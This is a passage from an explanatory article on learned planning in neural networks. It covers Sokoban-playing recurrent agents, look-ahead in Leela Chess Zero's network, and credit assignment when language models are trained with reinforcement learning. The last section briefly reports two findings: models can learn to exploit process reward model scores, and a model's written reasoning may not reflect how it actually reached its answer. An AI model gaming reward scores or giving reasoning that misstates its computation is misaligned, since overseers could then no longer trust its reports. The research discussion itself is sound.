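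The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, with 80 levels of each length. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14, or about one more step (three ticks) for every four extra squares. The decoded plans from example levels with the longest corridor suggest why. The network first plans to push the box onto the entrance target. During the thinking steps, the agent's planned path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when it reaches the entrance, the plan for the first box changes.

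The delay alone could just be the time a signal takes to travel down the corridor. Bush and colleagues also tested the link between the two parts of the plan. In 200 similar levels, none of which the agent solved without thinking steps, they marked the entrance target as a square the agent would step onto and left the plan for the box unchanged. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent often avoided the greedy push and solved the level, much as it did when it had time to think.

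This is stronger evidence than the long-route edits, because the experimenters changed a premise (the agent will need this square) and the network's conclusion changed to match (don't put a box there). In the second layer, editing the box's direction worked no better than a random edit, but in the third layer it worked much better than editing the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts in the second layer or between the second and the third.

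The researchers also changed the board during play. When they put a wall across a route the network had planned, the decoded plan switched to another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suspect that the network represents some routes as complete and doesn't look for better ones. The examples are handmade and the researchers report no success rates, but they come close to the more demanding test described earlier, in which a search should find a way around a new obstacle.

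### The channels that hold the plan

Probes can show that a network contains a plan, but not how it made the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore studied the weights of the network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had tested with thinking steps. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected and tried to label all 96 channels.

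| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future movement of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future movement of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future movement in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

Path channels are the 59 channels that represent future movement. A high activation at a square in a box-right channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. The network represents a route as a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next, so it doesn't need a list of moves, and a long route needs no more memory at each square than a short one.

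This scheme runs into difficulty when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels for roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose one box has to cross a square moving right and another has to cross it later moving down. A long-term channel holds "down" while the short-term "right" blocks it from the short-term channels. Once the first box has passed, "right" disappears and "down" moves into the short-term channels.

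To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have produced from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank hidden state. This erased anything the channels had built up over several steps but kept what they could compute in one. On medium levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other 37. Because there are more path channels, they also tried a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent.

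The researchers also used the labels to steer the agent. In a test on 10,000 moves, editing the box-movement channels according to their labels changed the agent's move 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for linear probes. For the agent's own movement, the channels had a success rate of 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probes. The researchers attribute the lower score for the agent channels to moves in which the agent is pushing a box, when those channels don't control its actions.

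### How the network builds a route

Each convolution applies a small grid of weights, called a kernel, around every square. Some kernels read the board and others connect one channel to another. From them, Taufeeque and colleagues reconstruct the following procedure:

1. Start. Kernels that read the board mark a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target.
2. Extend. Other kernels copy a path activation to the next square in the same direction. Some lengthen routes forwards from the boxes, and others lengthen them backwards from the targets.
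3. Turn. A weaker set of kernels copies the activation into the channel for a different direction. Because these kernels are weaker, a route usually runs straight until something stops it.
4. Stop. Walls, boxes and targets add negative values, which cancel any activation that spills onto them.
5. Prune. The extension kernels also carry negative values, so a route that runs into an obstacle weakens from its end backwards.
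6. Choose. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at every square, and the strongest direction survives.

All the squares go through these steps at once, so the network can extend several routes in a single tick. The extension kernels also encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, though nobody trained the network to predict the next position. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a transition model, the part of a planner that computes the result of each move.

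In one small level, a box can reach its target by two equally short routes, down then right or right then down. At the start, the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active on the box's square. Over the next few ticks, the network extends both routes from the box and from the target. The weights slightly favour "down", and by the last tick of the second step the "down" channel has suppressed the "right" channel. When the weights between the two channels were set to zero, both routes stayed active, so the network relies on those weights to choose between them.

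The network must then turn the route into a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so another kernel copies the box-down activation into an agent-down channel, one square higher. The agent channels then build a path from the agent to that square in much the same way. A last group of channels picks out the direction that is active at the agent's square. After the move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan that the agent just carried out.

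### What happens at a dead end

Without the pruning step, the network would only extend routes across the board. Taufeeque and colleagues designed a 20-by-20 level to show how pruning works. In this level, the route growing back from the target reaches a junction. Going straight has a stronger activation than turning, so the route continues straight, turns a corner further along and runs into a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall to the junction and weaken the activation for going straight. This lets the turn become active, and the new branch joins the route growing from the box.

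A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a dead-end branch has three squares: A at the junction, B after it and C beside the wall. All three start with an activation of 0.8, and the wall stays at −1. At each update, every square takes the average of its own activation and that of the next square towards the wall. A rival branch has an activation of 0.5 at the junction.

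| Update | A (junction) | B | C (beside the wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.10 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 0.24 | −0.44 | −0.89 |

For two updates, nothing changes at the junction. After the fourth, the activation there is weaker for the dead end than for the alternative path, so the network can switch to the alternative. A* does something similar when it abandons a bad path and expands another position on its frontier. The network has no frontier, but before the switch the alternative remains available as a weaker activation.

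When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations near the wall positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, looking for cases in which a planned move suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the drop in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

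The maze network described earlier also passed marks along corridors, but it never generated a route and then dropped it. The DRC generates routes, drops those that fail and keeps one that works, even on levels it was not trained on. This fits the definition of a search algorithm fairly well, though the way the DRC evaluates routes is a doubtful fit.

### How far the network evaluates its plans

In the 2025 version of their paper, subtitled "finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban", Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path activations act like a value function, because they gather positive and negative information along a route and the strongest route wins. The 2026 conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, doesn't mention a value function in its title or abstract. The abstract describes "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like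 algorithm". It still describes extension, pruning and backtracking, so the account of the mechanism is much the same, and the main change is that the value function interpretation is less prominent.

The newer wording suits the evidence better. In reinforcement learning, a value is an estimate of future return, and an experiment in the 2025 version suggests that path activations are not such estimates. Taufeeque and colleagues took a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the target, and started the network with plans for both, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both plans and kept the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer plan and two from the shorter, it kept the shorter one.

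The network seems to select whichever route's activations reach the target first and most strongly. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so six unnecessary pushes reduce the return by at least 0.6, but the path activations don't reflect this penalty. In ordinary play, the network still usually selects the shorter route, because routes start from nothing and grow about one square at a time.

The procedure can still count as a search, since breadth-first search also returns the first solution it finds, without scoring and comparing several. The network tests whether a route is possible, and the corridor experiments suggest that it detects some conflicts between parts of a plan. But nobody has shown that it predicts the outcomes of two complete solutions and picks the better one.

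Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimizer whose learned objective ignores plan length, a harmless difference from its reward. That description depends on treating the strength of a path as an objective. But the same numbers also record the plan, and any heuristic can influence the choice by adding to or subtracting from them. The heuristic is therefore much harder to separate from the search algorithm than in A*, where a programmer can replace the heuristic without changing the search loop.

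### Making the search reach further

The network solves the 20-by-20 level with the dead end but fails on versions 30 or 40 squares wide. Taufeeque and colleagues found that path activations fade as a route gets longer, so the plan stops growing after 10 to 15 squares. Because the network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, its kernels became only as strong as those boards require.

They multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, with no further training. The network then solved the dead-end level at sizes up to 40 by 40, and the zigzag levels described earlier at sizes up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15. The network's last layers accept only boards of the original size, so on larger boards a small, separately trained probe reads the moves from the hidden state. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack, while activations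 elsewhere changed chaotically.

The gain w in the toy model helps to explain this. If each extension multiplies an activation by 0.85, 14 per cent of it is left after 12 squares and only 0.15 per cent after 40. Multiplying that factor by 1.2 raises it to 1.02, so the signal survives the whole distance. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises it to 1.19, and wrong routes then grow so strong that pruning may not remove them. The real network limits how large its activations can get, so these figures are only a rough guide.

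This changes the search procedure directly. It adds no knowledge about corners, corridors or any other kind of position, but it lets the same procedure work over longer distances. A policy gradient can adjust the weights involved, since they are ordinary weights. On ten-by-ten boards, however, a longer reach would seldom earn more reward, so the gradient towards it would be weak. Training on larger boards might strengthen the same weights. Taufeeque and colleagues changed them by hand, so their experiment shows that a better setting exists, but not that reinforcement learning would find it.

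The researchers scaled all the kernels that feed the hidden state, including those that carry heuristics, so the experiment doesn't isolate the extension kernels either. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

### What the account leaves unexplained

The largest gap concerns the order in which the agent moves the boxes. Each position in an A* search records where all the boxes are. The DRC plans for each box separately, and no one has found a representation in it of the whole board as it will look ten pushes later. The level with the bend is difficult only because the order matters. The edits by Bush and colleagues show that a planned path for the agent can change the plan for a box, which would be enough for that level. But the agent also sometimes saves steps by moving one box part of the way, switching to a second and then returning to the first, and Taufeeque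 and colleagues can't explain what determines when it switches.

The researchers also can't label 21 of the channels. Some of these, which they call heuristics, seem to matter more on difficult levels. They don't know why routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets, rather than in every direction, when a box and a target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other. Deciding where to extend a route is search control, the part of the procedure that training would most need to improve, and it is one of the parts researchers understand least. Sometimes a small change to an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

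The kernels are less tidy than the six steps suggest. The clear patterns appear when the researchers average many kernels, and most of the individual kernels they display don't match the ideal pattern.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the weights of only one trained network. They are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban work the same way, but say they can't prove it. Bush and colleagues provide a partial check, since they trained a separate network for an eighth as long and also saw plans growing from both boxes and targets. But both networks have a grid of memory that matches the board, and their kernels apply the same rule at every square. A network without this layout might learn something else.

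Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in DRCs that make one tick or nine ticks per move, and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. The ResNet result supports the earlier suggestion that a ResNet can learn to search a few moves ahead within its layers, though a ResNet is still convolutional. Bush and colleagues have preliminary probing results for a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a simple maze game, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

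## Look-ahead in a chess network and what overrides it

The chess program Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, uses a transformer that processes each position in one pass through 15 layers, each with its own weights, and then outputs a move. The network therefore can't run one learned step repeatedly, as the recurrent Sokoban networks can. If it looks ahead, training must have spread the steps across different layers.

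Leela plays by combining its network with a Monte Carlo tree search, and it trains the network to choose moves in the same way as AlphaZero. Most of the research below switches the search off and studies the network's own choice of move. The network learned to imitate the share of visits that the tree search gave each move in earlier games, rather than learning from a policy gradient. For each move, training adjusts the network's score in proportion to the difference between this share and the network's own probability. If the search spent 90 per cent of its visits on a sacrifice and the network gave it a probability of 20 per cent, the difference is 0.7, so training raises the sacrifice's score strongly without the network having to try the move.

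Game results affect the choice of moves only indirectly, through the value estimates that guide the search. Leela can therefore show whether gradient descent can produce look-ahead in a fixed-depth network, but it is only weak evidence about whether reward alone could do the same.

### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, needed positions that simple heuristics would get wrong. They took 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move, and tested a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, on them. They dropped every puzzle in which the weak network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. From the rest, they kept those in which Leela's network gave each of these moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was fairly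 obvious, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turns separately, so the rook move is the third move. Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and the researchers guessed that it would store information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece lands, here h4.

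They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position by a single pawn or piece, chosen so that Leela's network no longer favored the winning move but the weak network's output hardly changed. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)).

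In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The altered square mattered most in early layers and the first move's landing square in late ones. Information about the third move therefore seems to reach the first move's landing square in time to affect the choice.

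The second line of evidence concerns how information moves between squares. A transformer does this through attention heads, which compute a weight for each pair of squares that sets how much one receives from the other. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that pair to zero, leaving the network's other attention weights, about 1.5 million, unchanged. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

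Other heads each match the moves of one type of piece. A "rook head" connects squares that a rook could travel between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square. They did the same with knight and bishop heads for knight and bishop moves. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. This is the best evidence that the network computes what a piece will do after it lands, and not only where it will land.

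Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. The prediction is somewhat easier because the probe starts from the first move's landing square and the network solves every puzzle in the set.

### Longer lines and other lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same methods on longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe also predicted the seventh move, the player's fourth, more accurately from the trained network than from a random one, though its accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

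The results depend heavily on which of the first three moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 matters most in puzzles like the one with the knight, where the first two moves land on the same square (g6) and the third lands elsewhere. If all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more, and if all three land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Some heads also behave differently when checkmate is near.

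This limits what we can conclude from the earlier averages. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection. The effects they measured are generally weaker in puzzles where the two moves land on different squares.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Altering squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, which Cruz takes as evidence that it considers several lines. We would expect this from a search, but a network that scored each first move separately by recognising patterns could do the same, because disrupting the pattern behind one move would leave the other with the higher score.

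### Calculation or pattern recognition

The network may have learned many tactical patterns, each a few moves long. It could then recognise the knight sacrifice on g6 as part of a familiar mating pattern that also includes a rook on h4. The probe would find the rook move because it belongs to the pattern, and patching h4 would disrupt it. Because the network has only 15 layers, such patterns could not extend very far ahead.

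Several results fit this reading. The network uses different heads for different arrangements of squares, as it might if it had learned one detector for each kind of tactic. Patching the opponent's reply has little effect when no other move in the line lands on the same square, although a player who calculates must consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter. The weak network can exclude only heuristics that it has learned, and Leela's network, which is more than 200 times as large, could hold many more.

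The heads that follow piece movements are harder to explain as memorised tactics, because they apply the same rule wherever the piece lands. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 also matters for fifth and seventh moves, and that the effect of a future move depends on similar relations between squares whether it is the third move or the fifth. This suggests that the network uses the same components for different future moves, whereas memorised tactics might need separate ones.

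The two readings may describe the same network, since a detector that checks enough consequences becomes a short search. All these puzzles come from human games, which are full of standard tactics. Positions where the standard tactic fails for a reason several moves away would be a harder test. There is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but nobody has yet shown it working out that a line fails and then switching to another, as the Sokoban network does.

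### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) covers puzzles it gets wrong. It uses a "logit lens", which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped early. The lens removes what the later layers would add and passes the unfinished activations to the part of the network that produces move probabilities.

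Sandmann and colleagues then had these cut-off networks play each other. The networks' chess ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network. (The layers are numbered from 0, so the last is layer 14.) This rise shows that the readouts are meaningful, but they are somewhat artificial because training never required the middle layers to choose a move.

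In many puzzles, the network ranks the right move first after some middle layer but not after the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In the revised version of their paper, they count 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same tests of difficulty. To exclude cases where the network can't play the rest of the winning line, they required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the preceding moves had been played.

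In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probability, in per cent, of this move and three others at different depths.

| Read out after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to d7 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
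| Layer 5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8 | 0.2 | 24.7 | 37.0 |

Before the first layer, the network ranks a rook move highest. After one layer, it already ranks the winning capture first, but probably for a bad reason. It is unlikely to have calculated a checkmate by then, and it probably just favours captures that give check, since it also gives 24 per cent to the capture on h2, which loses the game.

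In layer 12, by contrast, the winning capture goes from 2.6 to 27 times as likely as the capture on h2, so the network now distinguishes a good queen capture from a bad one. This layer contains the head that carries information back from the third move. When Sandmann and colleagues cut that one connection, the final probability of the winning move fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

The last two layers then favour quiet moves, and the network retreats its queen to c8. But when the researchers play each move and give the network the new position, it predicts a 99.8 per cent chance of Black winning after the capture on f1 and 0.3 per cent after the retreat.

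Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and got similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. Their probe found the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles and 90 per cent of solved ones.

They also tested whether look-ahead produced the right answer in the middle of the network. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed signs of look-ahead and the right move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the connection in layer 12 displaced the right move in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 5.8 per cent when they cut the head's strongest other connection. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These figures are lower bounds on how often look-ahead was responsible, because the information can take other routes. But in more than half of the puzzles the right move stayed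 on top after both cuts, possibly because of a bias toward checks and captures.

### A preference for safe play

The right move leads to a sacrifice in 87 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safety. To measure it, they took formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, that score features such as the safety of a player's king and the threats against a player's pieces. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of moves would improve each feature on average:

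average change = Σ π(m) × (change in the feature after move m).

In 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess programs, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. A layer's preference for king safety can be measured by averaging the change each move makes to it, weighted by the probability the layer gives that move. Suppose one move improves king safety by 40 points and another worsens it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has an average change of −2, and a layer that reverses the probabilities has an average change of 22.

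The researchers then calculated which direction of change in the activations would strengthen each preference, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The best setting, applied after layer 13, made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7 per cent of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

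This shows that a preference related to safety contributes to the mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the push released answers the network had already calculated, because with the same push the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold moves often solve puzzles, so a bolder network will solve more of them whether or not it looked ahead correctly. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the push merely favours captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that the threat feature works better than its link to such moves would predict. They haven't traced how the late layers implement the preference, and they ran the steering experiments on only one network, although forgotten puzzles also appear in four others.

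### When a procedure and a heuristic compete

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. With that as its training target, the network would have learned to play the winning move if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, so the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

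Training could produce such a preference. Suppose, for illustration, that the look-ahead favours a sacrifice in 100 training positions, but the sacrifice works in only 30 because the look-ahead has missed a defence in the others. If the late layers can't tell these cases apart, they minimise the loss by giving the sacrifice a probability of 0.3 every time. The network then plays safe in all 100 positions, including the 30 in which its look-ahead was right. Training on reward would favour the same caution if a failed sacrifice lost about as much reward as a successful one gained. Nobody has measured how often Leela's look-ahead is wrong in ordinary games, but overriding it in this way would be sensible if it isn't reliable enough.

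The override would also be harder to undo with a policy gradient than by imitating a search. In the puzzle above, the network gives the winning move a probability of 0.058. If the search gave that move 93 per cent of its visits, imitation would push its score up in proportion to 0.93 − 0.058, or about 0.87. With a policy gradient and a reward of 1 for the winning move and 0 for any other, the average push is 0.058 × (1 − 0.058), or about 0.055, which is about 16 times weaker. The push is weaker because the agent rarely plays the move and so rarely learns that it wins. An agent that learns from reward could therefore keep a useful procedure for a long time without acting on its results.

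In the Sokoban network, editing the plan usually changes the move, so the plan normally decides what the agent does. Look-ahead is one of several influences on the move in Leela's network, and a preference learned by the same training can outweigh it, so finding a procedure inside a network doesn't show that the procedure decides the move.

This also makes improvement harder to interpret. A network might solve more puzzles after further training because it looks ahead more accurately, or because its late layers give the same look-ahead more weight. To tell which, researchers would have to compare copies of the network saved during training, measuring how well each one represents future moves and how strongly those representations affect its choice.

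## Search in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, which produces a base model. Many developers then give it mathematics or programming problems, let it write out its reasoning, and reward it when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. Researchers call this second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It usually uses a policy gradient method that treats each token as an action.

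Suppose a language model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 221. It might write that it will try 7, find that 7 leaves a remainder, and then try 13, which works. The model has generated an option, evaluated it, dropped it and moved on to another, all in text. These search steps are actions with their own probabilities, like the imaginary moves in Thinker, so a policy gradient can credit them directly. In the Sokoban network, the search could receive credit only through backpropagation from real moves.

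Writing out intermediate steps also lets a transformer do more computation than its fixed number of layers would otherwise allow. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* in which the model receives the links of two chains in scrambled order and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. They prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no transformer of fixed depth can do this reliably in one step for chains of every length. But a transformer with a single layer can do it if it writes down each link as it goes.

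Unlike Thinker, the model has no separate simulator, so it has to work out for itself whether 7 divides 221. A mistaken check can make it abandon a good line of reasoning or continue a bad one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they can check it against something external.

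The text may also misrepresent what the model computed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that reward for correct answers doesn't ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. A model could write "let me check" when its answer is already determined. As with probes, researchers have to intervene to find out whether the text affects the answer.

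### One score for a whole answer

A common way to turn rewards into credit is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and answer i gets the reward rᵢ. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, GRPO compares each reward with those of the whole group:

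Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Aᵢ, the answer's advantage, replaces Gₜ − bₜ in the policy gradient and multiplies ∇log π for every token in the answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a version that subtracts the mean without dividing.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

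Suppose that in the correct answer, the model tries 7, rejects it, writes a paragraph on the history of prime numbers, and then tries 13. Every token gets 1.73, including those in the useless paragraph. In one of the wrong answers, the model might correctly rule out 7 and 11 before making a mistake with 13. The tokens in the correct checks get −0.58, the same as those in the mistake.

Accidental credit cancels out over many groups, as it does for useless moves in a game, but a habit that is more common in right answers gets credit whether or not it helped produce them. All the tokens in an answer also share one score, and Zhang's survey reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on a recent mathematics competition.

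Even when all of a model's choices receive equal credit, a policy gradient barely adjusts those the model was already almost certain to make. Training therefore has the most effect where the model was undecided, for example about whether to go back or carry on, which is a form of search control.

If all four answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets at least one correct answer in only about one of every 250 groups.

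### Finer credit for steps of reasoning

Researchers have developed many ways to credit parts of an answer separately. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Some methods branch from intermediate steps. VinePPO, for example, has the model write several continuations from a point in an answer and estimates the value at that point as the proportion that succeed. Other methods credit each step with progress, the change it makes to the predicted outcome. This is the same idea as the per-simulation credit in MCTSnets.

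The table shows credit for progress in an invented answer. The model starts with a 25 per cent chance of success and ends with the correct answer.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Credit for progress | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 0.25 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Starts a wrong line | 0.10 | −0.15 | 1.73 |
| Notices and goes back | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1.73 |
| Makes a useless detour | 0.30 | 0 | 1.73 |
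| Starts the right line | 0.90 | +0.60 | 1.73 |
| Gives the correct answer | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.73 |

The progress credits add up to 0.75, which is the reward minus the group's mean. GRPO would give every token that full amount before scaling, while the progress credits divide it among the steps. The credit is positive for going back, negative for the wrong line and zero for the detour. However, sampling eight continuations after each of the six steps would mean generating 48 extra partial answers.

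A process reward model reduces this computation by learning to score steps. Math-Shepherd labels a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer, and a separate network can then learn to predict the labels. But the language model being trained can learn to exploit the scores. Suppose one answer has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has two steps that each score 0.9. Adding up the scores favours the first answer, 2.8 to 1.8, even though it contains a bad error. PURE instead uses the lowest score from each step onwards, so extra high-scoring steps can't make up for a bad one.

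Most of the evidence for these methods measures how often or how quickly models succeed. VinePPO reportedly achieved better results than ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, and a method called SPRO trained 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. A model could make either gain by calculating more accurately, without changing how it searches. The evidence on HICRA is more relevant because it concerns planning. Its developers found that models first acquired routine skills, such as calculation, and then strategic planning. They also found that concentrating credit on tokens that express plans worked considerably better than spreading it evenly. But this comparison also measures success, and doesn't show that the model considered more options or dropped bad ones sooner.

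Some evidence suggests that coarse credit can damage a search. Zhang's survey describes an "echo trap", in which agents that receive one score for a long task settle into safe, repetitive behaviour. Turn-PPO, which credits each exchange with the environment as a unit, trained more stably than its PPO baselines on tasks that included Sokoban.

To show that finer-grained credit assignment improves the search itself, researchers could compare models that are equally accurate at individual steps. They could measure how many lines of reasoning each model tries and how far it follows a wrong one before backtracking.

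### Adding abilities or selecting among them

The reasoning habits that language models show after reinforcement learning may have been there before it. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning when rewarded for correct answers, which suggested that reinforcement learning can produce new ways of reasoning. Researchers often associate such training with reflective words like "Wait". *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that point to earlier origins. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that base models already backtrack and verify, and Venhoff and colleagues (2025) concluded that training mainly teaches models when to use such behaviours.

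The table separates three things that training might do to a model that factors numbers like 221.

| Outcome | How the model changes |
|---|---|
| A new procedure | It used to stop after a failed attempt, and now it goes back and tries another number |
| An existing procedure used more often | It sometimes went back before, and now it does so whenever an attempt fails |
| Better guesses within the same procedure | It goes back as often as before, but it tries likelier numbers and divides more accurately |

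The best-known evidence in the dispute comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training often improved pass@1, but with many attempts the base models caught up with the trained ones and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach.

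Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters. They trained it using GRPO and no worked examples, then tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Attempts allowed | Base model solves (%) | Trained model solves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
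| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

The base model's last figure may overstate how well it reasons. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23 per cent of the time. A model that has narrowed the possibilities would guess correctly more often, even without a valid solution.

The two models could also reason differently despite equal results at 256 attempts. Pass@k relies on someone outside the model to recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. A trained model might try several approaches within one answer and choose between them itself. It would then do much better on a single attempt but might still solve no more problems in 256. The trained model's answers averaged about 6,500 tokens, twice the length of the base model's, and it solved about as many problems in one attempt as the base model did in four.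 It may have learned to search within its answer, but more accurate calculation could also explain these results.

### What the trained model changes

To find out where the improvement comes from, Zhang and colleagues intervened while the base model was writing. At each step, they compared the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's. If the two matched, the base model wrote as usual. If they differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. They also tried several simpler changes.

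| Change to the base model | Correct on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does | 13.2 |
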